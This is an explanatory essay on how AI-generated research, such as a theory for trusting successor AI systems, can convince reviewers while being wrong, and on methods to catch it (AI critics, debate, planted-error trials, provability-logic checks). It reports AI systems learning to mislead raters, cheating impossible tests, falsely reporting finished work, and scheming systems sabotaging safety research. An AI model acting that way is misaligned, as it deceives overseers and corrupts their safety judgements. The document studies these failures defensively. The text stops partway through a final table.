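An AI system can write a wrong theory that convinces careful reviewers even if the system was trying to get the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen under a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The plan could fail because the first agents are scheming and sabotage the work. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to make the next generation safe, in which case people would know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a third outcome, in which the agents are not scheming and the evidence looks strong but contains serious errors that nobody has noticed.

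Under such a plan, people would use a theory of reflective reasoning to decide when one generation may vouch for the next, so an unnoticed error in the theory would affect every later approval.

### Training on approval

Companies train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers and then adjusting the systems to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This removes the errors that the raters notice but not the ones they miss.

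Suppose a system makes mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 answers, and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training then removes 90% of the noticeable mistakes and none of the others. The system now makes 28 mistakes, of which reviewers notice eight. It has become much more accurate, but reviewers who used to catch 80% of its mistakes now catch 29%. They would think its error rate had fallen to 0.8%, when it is 2.8%.

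Training can also make unnoticed errors more common, because an answer that hides a weakness may get a better rating than one that admits it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on ratings for answering questions about a long text and for writing programs, without asking the models to mislead anyone. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

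More capable models still do something similar when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own evaluations on impossible programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

How a system handles impossible tasks matters especially in reflective reasoning, because some of the most natural requests in the field are impossible. If a company asks for something that Löb's theorem rules out, the system should say so. But a system that has learned to deliver something might instead return a vacuous theorem, or a weaker theorem described as the one requested.

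Unless it has a bug, a proof assistant's kernel rejects every invalid step, so a system trained against it can't learn to get invalid steps accepted. But the system could still learn to win approval with a theorem that is weaker than its explanation claims, or with a faulty definition that passes every test reviewers apply.

### Proofs that look right

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) asked GPT-5 to prove five simple conjectures they had written in their own speciality, a branch of optimisation. As far as they knew, nobody had published these conjectures, and they expected a strong student to be able to solve each within a day. For each, they gave GPT-5 a short description and one or two related papers. It produced nearly correct proofs for three, and in one of these it found a valid result that refuted their conjecture. It failed on the other two, which required combining ideas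 from different proofs. They write that the two wrong proofs "initially appeared plausible and even convincing", and that only a detailed examination exposed deep flaws.

One of the failures shows what made a wrong proof convincing. GPT-5 first repeated known results, so Feldman and Karbasi asked for something more general. After about twelve minutes it returned what it called a complete, self-contained proof. According to its own notes, the new theorem agreed with published results in three special cases, which is one of the first things an expert would check. But one step took a valid lower bound and dropped a factor that is usually less than 1, which made the bound larger without justification. This is like saying that a tank must hold at least 100 litres because it holds at least 0.8 × 100. GPT-5 also added a comment explaining why another doubtful step was harmless, but the explanation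 applied to a different inequality.

The evidence covers only five conjectures and one model from 2025. Feldman and Karbasi say they kept the test small because checking each proof took so much work. They were also checking claims in their own field, so reviewers of a theory in a less familiar field would probably take longer.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began a series of trials with harder problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their own research, with the answers kept encrypted for a short time. In the organisers' own tests, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but Scientific American reported that only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. Readers therefore could not tell from the systems' confidence which proofs to believe.

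OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions and published its attempts on 14 February. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company at first thought the proof for Problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. By 20 February it gave five proofs a high chance of being correct and was still waiting for experts to review several others. OpenAI's staff had sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify a proof after experts commented on it, and for some problems they had picked the best of a few attempts. These practices make a proof easier to read, but they can also make a wrong proof more convincing. Liu reports that a majority of assessors accepted six proofs by Google DeepMind's Aletheia system.

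In June the organisers ran a stricter trial, testing four systems on ten new problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions handled the routine parts of an argument in detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the results they needed. One rejected solution relied on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work, but the lemma does not seem to appear in the cited sources, and the referees found a counterexample to it. Another solution tried to prove the opposite of the right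 answer and spent most of its length verifying an unnecessary hypothesis that it had added.

Careful routine work is persuasive because a human author who writes out the easy steps has probably thought about the hard ones too. An AI system can write out easy steps with almost no effort, so readers can't infer this any more. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step of a 50-step proof is false, a reader who checks ten at random has only a 20% chance of finding it.

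Lean would check easy and hard steps equally strictly. In a theory of reflective reasoning, however, the hardest step may be a claim in ordinary prose that Lean can't check, such as "this definition captures what it means to trust a successor". Forty thousand lines of valid proof could follow, and all of them would be easier to get right than that claim.

AI systems are making fewer mistakes in mathematics. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of the third *First Proof* trial. Of ten new problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and an academic system called ProofCouncil solved nine. Three other systems solved four, three and none. The system that solved three declined to answer five others, which is more useful to a reader than five confident mistakes. The problems and the systems changed between trials, so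 the scores are only a rough measure of how fast the systems are improving.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this improvement will carry over to definitions and philosophical arguments. They expect less progress where people's judgement is a poor guide, even if a system has learned to reason carefully where people can check it. AI systems' skill at writing doesn't show otherwise, because people can judge writing and training could reward it directly. The *First Proof* trials can't settle the matter, because in every round the people who set the problems already had the answers.

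### Strange mistakes and shared ones

Reviewers know from experience where people tend to make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes in other places. For example, an AI agent might write a test of whether another model is scheming and save it as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the other model that it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it.

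A proof assistant's kernel rejects mistakes in a proof whether or not people have seen them before. It doesn't check whether the definitions capture the intended concepts, and the known test cases for theories of self-trust mostly come from mistakes human theorists have made. An AI system's definition might treat two successors as the same because their programs have the same name. Reviewers would be unlikely to test for this because a human theorist wouldn't write such a definition.

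AI-written research is also more likely than human research to repeat the same mistake across studies, because copies of a model share the same weights and training data, while people differ in their training and habits. If ten studies by the same model agree, reviewers may count them as ten independent pieces of evidence when they amount to only one.

Suppose that the company wants to know whether its model fits the theory about trusting successors, and at first thinks it's as likely to fit as not. An AI system runs ten studies, and all of them support the theory. A study always supports the theory if the model fits it, and does so one time in three if the model doesn't. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model doesn't fit is now about one in 59,000. But perhaps all ten assume that the reasons a model writes down are the reasons it acts on. If there is a 10% chance that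 this assumption is false, and a false assumption would make all ten studies support the theory whether or not the model fits, then the chance that the model doesn't fit is about 9%. It would still be about 9% after another hundred favourable studies that made the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues think this problem can make a safety assessment badly wrong even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty. Formal proofs avoid it because one valid proof is enough and nobody has to add up evidence, but it arises when people use experiments to decide whether a theorem applies to a neural network.

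A system can also carry a mistake from one stage of the work to the next. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes how OpenAI produced ten results that it released in August. A model wrote the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. If the model misreads a definition when writing an argument, it may well misread it the same way when formalizing the result, and the formal theorem will then agree with the written argument because both contain the same mistake.

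An AI system that produces a theory of reflective reasoning might also invent the measure by which people judge later work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a measure spreads to all the research that tries to score well on it. For example, if the system's definition of a safe handover ignores goals that an agent can put off forever, every approval rule later designed to satisfy that definition may have the same fault.

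### Too much to read

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came from an unreleased model and fall into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. If a referee spent twelve hours on each manuscript, the time Leike gives for reviewing a machine learning paper, reading them all would take more than four years of full-time work, and mathematics papers often need much longer.

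OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them, which affected a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The fourteen revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims and clarified hypotheses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

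Seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because nobody could have read most of them in a day. Only about 42% of the main results have formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland, who kept the record of checks on the Riemann proof, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was most concerned about the proofs without formal verification. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the model's reliability.

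Liu reports that a checking tool he helped develop found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived correction. This suggests that the model is better at reaching true conclusions than at proving them, at least on the problems it selected to write up. That ability is less useful for a theory of reflective reasoning, because people couldn't use an experiment or an agreed answer to identify which conclusions are true despite faulty arguments.

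Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

A manuscript's readability doesn't establish whether it is correct. But people who can't read everything will start with the papers that are clear, familiar and interesting, and may never get to the others. The papers that become influential will then be the most persuasive, whether or not they are the most accurate. Bowkis and colleagues discuss having an AI agent choose a small number of key papers for people to read, and note that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers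 matter.

Volume is a smaller problem for formal proofs, because kernels can check even millions of lines in minutes. But an AI system could deliver fifty theories of reflective reasoning in a week, each with its own definitions, and people would have to read every definition they relied on. The company would do better to ask for one theory with as few new definitions as possible.

### Arguments people cannot evaluate

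Bowkis and colleagues think people may be unable to follow some arguments. These arguments could depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read. A kernel can check a proof of that kind, but not a reason for preferring one definition of trust to another. If the reviewers can't follow that reason, they can only report whether they find the theory convincing.

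The better the system can argue for a false theory, the less we learn when reviewers find its theory convincing. Suppose reviewers think a theory has an even chance of being right, and they find 90% of right theories and 30% of wrong ones convincing. A theory that convinces them then has a 75% chance of being right. If the system argues so well that they find 95% of right theories and 80% of wrong ones convincing, the chance is only 54%. The reviewers might feel more certain in the second case, even though the theory is barely more likely to be right than they thought before reading it.

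*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading a logician to accept a definition, and logicians expect to look for mistakes. But these results are still a reason not to treat a reviewer's conviction as strong evidence that a theory is right, especially when the argument is in prose and the reviewer can't test it.

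### What researchers report about AI systems today

Current AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what a good result would be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who were well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions, rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that working code and a finished paper are poor evidence of good research.

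Researchers in agent foundations describe a similar gap. In a 2026 online discussion, two who work together said that one of them tries to hand work to a language model at least once a day. They find the models most useful as a better search engine for known facts relevant to their problem. Occasionally a model combines several such facts to complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. Models have also greatly sped up their programming. For anything new, though, they called the models "almost always useless", because they string together words that sound relevant but make no sense. The two researchers were still testing the newest models, which were clearly better at the things earlier models already did fairly well.

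This is the experience of two people, and other researchers may get better results with other methods. But text that sounds relevant and makes no sense is a bigger danger to outsiders than to specialists. The two researchers can dismiss it because they know the subject, while a company's reviewers who have never worked on self-trust might mistake it for a difficult theory they don't yet understand.

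Some evidence suggests that AI systems can contribute useful definitions. Liu describes how two mathematicians, Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch, used an AI system called Pharos on two related problems, one about networks of shortest paths and the other about a kind of billiards. Bosch suggested that the problems might fit a common framework, and within an hour Pharos produced a manuscript that unified them, including the definition that made the framework work. The mathematicians then spent several days simplifying and clarifying the proof. They could judge the definition because it had to cover two problems they already understood. Reviewers of a theory of reflective reasoning could similarly ask whether its definition covers both agents that act on proof and agents that assign probabilities.

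Nobody has a good general way to measure AI systems' ability to produce useful definitions and frameworks. Abouzaid and colleagues limit their trials to proofs and say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would test this ability. AI companies can therefore report how many proofs their systems get right but not how many good definitions they find.

### Deliberate deception

A scheming system could produce any of these errors on purpose. Even if training had not pushed its errors towards what reviewers overlook, it could look for their blind spots itself and exploit them, for instance by choosing a definition with a loophole that only it had noticed. A kernel would still reject its invalid proofs unless the system found a bug to exploit. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside, and they note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the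 models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. More capable systems may be harder to catch. An honest system can help people look for its mistakes, while a scheming one would report minor faults and leave out the one it was relying on. A scheming system would also have a strong reason to corrupt a theory of reflective reasoning in particular, since people would use that theory to decide which successors to trust.

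## Ways to detect a persuasive wrong answer

To find faults in the paper on trusting successors, the company's reviewers need methods that don't depend on the system that wrote it. Researchers have tested several, mostly on mathematics and factual questions with known answers.

### AI critics

The most obvious method is to ask another AI system to look for errors. This worked badly in a 2025 test, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, which measured whether AI models could find known errors in research papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched one, so a reader would have had to check about sixteen reports for each known error found. When the researchers ran a model eight times, it rarely found the same errors again. Later that year, *To Err Is Human* reported better results with published papers about AI. Its checker looked for objective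 mistakes and proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of those it identified.

OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints, separates the work of suspecting an error from the work of confirming it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe how it checks a written proof:

1. A model cuts the proof in two at a sensible point, then cuts each half in two. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces.
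2. For each piece, a proposer reads the whole proof but concentrates on that piece, and reports anything that might be wrong.
3. A validator takes one reported error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this sixteen times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any single error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

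Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues wanted to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while losing at most 5% of the correct ones. They used weak models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so that the checker could not reliably solve the problems itself. For comparison, they had the same model judge each whole proof sixteen times and counted the votes. On the research problems from the *First Proof* trials, voting rejected 35.9% of the wrong proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%, or 62.3% after extra training for the validator. Using up to 64 votes helped very little, because repeated votes average out a model's random mistakes but not the ones it makes every time.

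These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues picked the threshold using the same proofs they tested it on. Even so, about two in five wrong proofs got through. If 1% of the theories that an AI system writes are sound, reviewers would have to read about 68 theories for every sound one with voting, and about 45 with OSVerify. That is a real reduction, but nearly all the theories they read would still be wrong, with faults that the critic had failed to detect.

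With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI reviewers missed. Liu describes a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, a branch of algebra, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted and another AI system reviewed. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof and three further AI reviews found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke it. OSVerify also found an error that twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over fifty years. Liu helped write both OSVerify and the Manin proof, so it would be good for other people to repeat the comparison. OSVerify also passed three proofs of open conjectures that experts later confirmed, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply object to everything.

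This division of work suits research on self-trust, where counterexamples are much harder to find than to confirm. A proposer could report that an argument assumes without proof that whatever is provable is true (□φ → φ). Or it could report that agents who meet the paper's definition of trust would all leave the button for someone else to press. A validator could confirm either report by following a few lines, but it couldn't settle whether taking one box in Newcomb's problem is a serious error. OSVerify's extra training also relied on reference answers that showed which errors were serious, and nobody has such answers for definitions of trust.

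### Debate

A critic may not search thoroughly for errors if it isn't rewarded for finding them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed making two AI systems compete. Each defends a different answer to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

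The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to something small. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long, complicated change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function on that input, and the critic objects to one step, where the function calls a software library. They now disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and the judge can look that up without reading the program.

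A debate about the rule for trusting successors could go the same way. One system claims that the rule never approves an unsafe successor, and the other describes an unsafe successor that the rule would approve. The first replies that the definition excludes this successor because its proof system is too weak. The second points to a line in the definition that allows it, and the judge reads that line.

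Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that in a debate where both sides play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can reach correct answers to problems far beyond what it could solve alone. But their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and real debaters can get stuck.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater turns an easy question into many hard ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims is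 false but can't tell which, so it challenges one at random, and the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will see that the dishonest debater's final claim is true.

This problem arose unintentionally in Barnes's experiments, and it could also arise in research on reflective reasoning. Löb's theorem, like the test for primes, can show that an argument is wrong without showing where. If a 300-page prose argument concludes that a consistent system can prove all its own proofs reliable, anyone who knows the theorem knows that the argument contains a mistake. A judge who insisted on seeing the faulty step might side with the wrong debater.

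Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to deal with this, in which the two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges a small claim directly.

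The prover earns points mainly for correctly saying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and it earns more when they are further off. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. The prover therefore gains little, and the estimator no longer has to find the flaw.

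In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can provably match a dishonest prover on average without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

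For example, suppose that 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works. If a random 20 of those 80 are wrong, each has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. A deduction in which every step matters is much less stable. If it has 1,000 steps and a random one is false, each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 1,000. For such a deduction, this kind of debate saves no work compared with checking every step.

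Debate is more useful for checking the claim that the theory applies to the company's model than for checking the theory's proofs, which a kernel can already do. That claim would depend on many experiments, none of them decisive. But Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, think existing forms of debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and experiments on a single model would probably share many.

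The protocol's history includes a good example of a persuasive wrong answer. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of its overall probability. Three of the paper's six authors later found and corrected the mistake.

### How well people judge debates

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Around 2023 and 2024, several groups found that debate helped people or weaker AI models answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters in 2024, the judge did not consistently do better with debate than alone. That result is more relevant to the company, because its reviewers can read the whole theory.

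The newest experiment with people is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and selected ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not rise when a single AI system instead argued for one of the statements and answered the person's questions.

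Debate clearly helped, but these judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, so a reviewer's confidence is some evidence of accuracy, but only about a quarter of judgements were that confident. All the questions had factual answers that anyone could have looked up. The question of which definition of trust is right has no such answer, so a debate about it would probably be harder to judge.

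Weaker AI models did not reliably improve with the same debates. Of five commercial models that judged without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. One small open model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. Stronger models solved programming and logic problems, and weaker models judged the answers with or without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges who heard a critic did much less checking of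 their own. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the study did not include questions without clear answers. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Reviewers of a theory should check an objection rather than count it as a vote against the theory. They should also find out beforehand whether the critic spots faulty theories better than they do, since otherwise hearing from it may make them less careful.

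Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for judging a finished theory. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training makes AI systems less likely to find ways of scoring well without doing the task. They also cite an experiment in which debate training made models better at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An AI system trained this way might write a sounder theory or a more persuasive unsound one.

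### Trials with known answers

Reviewers can't tell how much to trust a critic or a debate until they have tested it on theories they already know to be right or wrong. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended a randomised trial for this. Researchers take an AI system's answer and make a second copy with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees only one version and decides whether it contains the flaw. Some evaluators work alone and others use the method being tested, so the difference in accuracy between the groups shows how much the method helps.

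In a study by Leike and his colleagues, people found more flaws in summaries of texts when they read an AI system's criticisms. This held for summaries written by people, summaries written by AI systems, and summaries with a deliberately added flaw. Leike admitted that the added flaws were probably too easy to find. He would rather have an AI system write them and discard any that people notice without help. An audience member objected that evaluators might then detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

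Research on self-trust provides good material for planted errors. In Fallenstein's 2013 sequence, for example, changing "consistent" to "sound" in the added axiom makes every system prove something false. The company could give half its reviewers the original and half the altered version, with the names and history removed. Anyone who missed the planted error would probably miss a similar one in the paper on trusting successors.

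The trial has to count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose reviewers object to 70% of the altered papers but also to 40% of the sound ones. If they initially give a new theory an even chance of being flawed and then find nothing to object to, that chance falls to 33%. Ignoring the false alarms would give 23%.

A reviewer or an AI critic that has read Fallenstein's paper might recognise the altered axiom from memory, so the company would also need research that the critic can't have seen. Nie and colleagues could rule out memory on two of their three sets of problems because those sets appeared after the models they tested. The company could similarly use papers published after a critic's training data ends. The mistake in prover-estimator debate would be an excellent test case, since experts made it by accident, it was in a definition, and the corrected version is public. The company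 could give the earlier version to a critic whose training data ends before the correction and see whether it objects to the definition of stability.

Few cases are this good, and a critic that finds the fault in ten out of ten may still be unreliable. A critic that misses a quarter of such faults would find all ten about 6% of the time.

### Deriving the theory twice

The company could also ask another AI system, or a separate team of people, to solve the same problem without seeing the first answer. There are usually many more wrong answers than right ones, so two independent solvers who agree are probably both right.

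Mathematics already has an example of a second derivation by another AI, though perhaps not by design. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Days later, according to Liu, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. The second disproof added little, because nine mathematicians had already checked the first and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the two were independent. A second derivation would be worth more for a theory that people could not check so well.

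Agreement between two solvers is stronger evidence for a theory when they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that two systems each have an even chance of finding the right theory, independently of each other. If their wrong theories match only 5% of the time, a theory they agree on has a 95% chance of being right. If their wrong theories match 60% of the time, because both systems learned the same misleading ideas from the same sources, the chance is about 63%. AI models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. If most of the literature defines trust as believing whatever a successor proves, both systems may start from that definition, and their agreement will mostly reflect the literature.

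Carro and colleagues saw a related problem when AI judges discussed a debate after some of them had been told to begin with a false belief. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who were outnumbered but right changed to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were outnumbered and wrong corrected themselves 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate but didn't help the panels of copies. If the company wants a second derivation, it should therefore use a different model, preferably one not exposed to the research on self-trust, although such a model would also be less likely to succeed.

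Agreement between independent efforts has occasionally persuaded people that a definition is right. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a definition of what it means for a procedure to be computable. Church used a notation for functions and Turing used an imaginary machine, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. Most mathematicians took this as strong evidence that both had captured the intuitive idea, a claim that no proof could establish. Two theories of trust that began from different ideas and turned out to be equivalent would be similar evidence.

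Disagreement between two theories is also useful. If a successor is acceptable under one theory but not the other, reviewers have a specific case to think about that neither they nor the two systems had to invent.

### Agents small enough to compute

For some very simple agents, a computer can work out what a definition implies, so people don't need to rely on anyone's judgement about it. The best-known examples play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues analysed a version where the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in T that the other program will cooperate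 with it, and otherwise defects. Another, DefectBot, always defects.

FairBot's behaviour against a copy of itself is hard to guess. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both might wait forever for the other to go first. If A means "the first copy cooperates" and B means "the second copy cooperates", then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, where □ again means "T proves". Against DefectBot, if F means "FairBot cooperates" and D means "DefectBot cooperates", then F ↔ □D, and D is false.

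These sentences contain only □ and the ordinary words "and", "or", "not" and "if". Provability logic, the theory of such sentences, is decidable, which means that a computer can always work out whether one of them is provable. For a pair of agents like these, it can do so by filling in a table one step at a time:

- At step 0, count every sentence that begins with □ as true.
- At each later step, count □φ as true if φ was true at every earlier step.
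- Stop when the values no longer change. The last row describes what the programs actually do.

| Step | FairBot against its copy | DefectBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot cooperates with its copy and defects against DefectBot, as one would want. Step 0 is the case where T is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Step 1 is the case where T is consistent but would become inconsistent if we added the axiom "T is consistent". Later steps follow the same pattern. If everything T proves is true, the real situation lies beyond all of these steps, so only the value they settle on counts.

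The table also shows what the agents can prove, because T proves one of these sentences exactly when it is true at every step. So T proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Löb's theorem gives the same result, because T can show that if it proves "both cooperate", then both do. But T does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that is false at step 0. FairBot defects only if T has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and T can't rule out such a proof without proving its own consistency.

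The process always ends quickly because a sentence that begins with □ can change from true to false but never back, and once a step passes in which no such sentence changes, nothing changes again. Two agents whose definitions contain ten such sentences will settle by step 10.

This makes it possible to find a fault in a definition without anyone being clever enough to suspect it. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could score more by defecting. One might try to improve it by adding a second condition: cooperate only if T proves that the other program will cooperate with you, and T also proves that the other program would defect against DefectBot. This looks sensible, and FairBot really does defect against DefectBot. But the new program fails against FairBot:

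| Step | FairBot against DefectBot | New program against FairBot | FairBot against new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | Defects |

The new program can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot, and FairBot then defects too. The program also defects against its own copy. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It checks the second condition, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, in a stronger system made by adding to T the axiom that T is consistent. The proof exists in that system, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself while defecting against a program that always cooperates.

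The same method exposes the fault in one of the failed approval rules for successors, which lets an action pass if it is safe or if T proves that it passes. For an unsafe action, "it passes" is then equivalent to "T proves that it passes". In the table, the unsafe action passes at step 0, and therefore at every later step. A program could quickly find this fault, and any similar fault in a new rule that people can express in the same language.

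Reviewers could ask for the paper's definition of trust to be written in this language, then compute a table of how agents that follow it behave with every other agent up to a certain size. The table would be short enough for people to check by hand. The translation might be wrong, as with any formal statement. But if the theory's explanation predicts cooperation or approval and the table shows something else, either the theory or the translation is mistaken.

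Testing small cases also misses many errors. The procrastination paradox appears only with an endless line of agents, so a computer could test lines of every length up to a million and find nothing wrong. Provability logic becomes undecidable once its sentences can contain "for every number", as many statements about successors would have to. It also doesn't cover agents that assign probabilities, such as logical inductors. It assumes that agents can search for proofs forever, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with a limited search, and showed that they can cooperate in a similar way.

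### What each method can reach

None of the methods covers all four parts of the AI system's paper, and people have tried most of them only on proofs and questions of fact. The entries about definitions and real models are therefore largely informed guesses.

| Method | Proofs | Formal statements | Definitions | Application to a real model |
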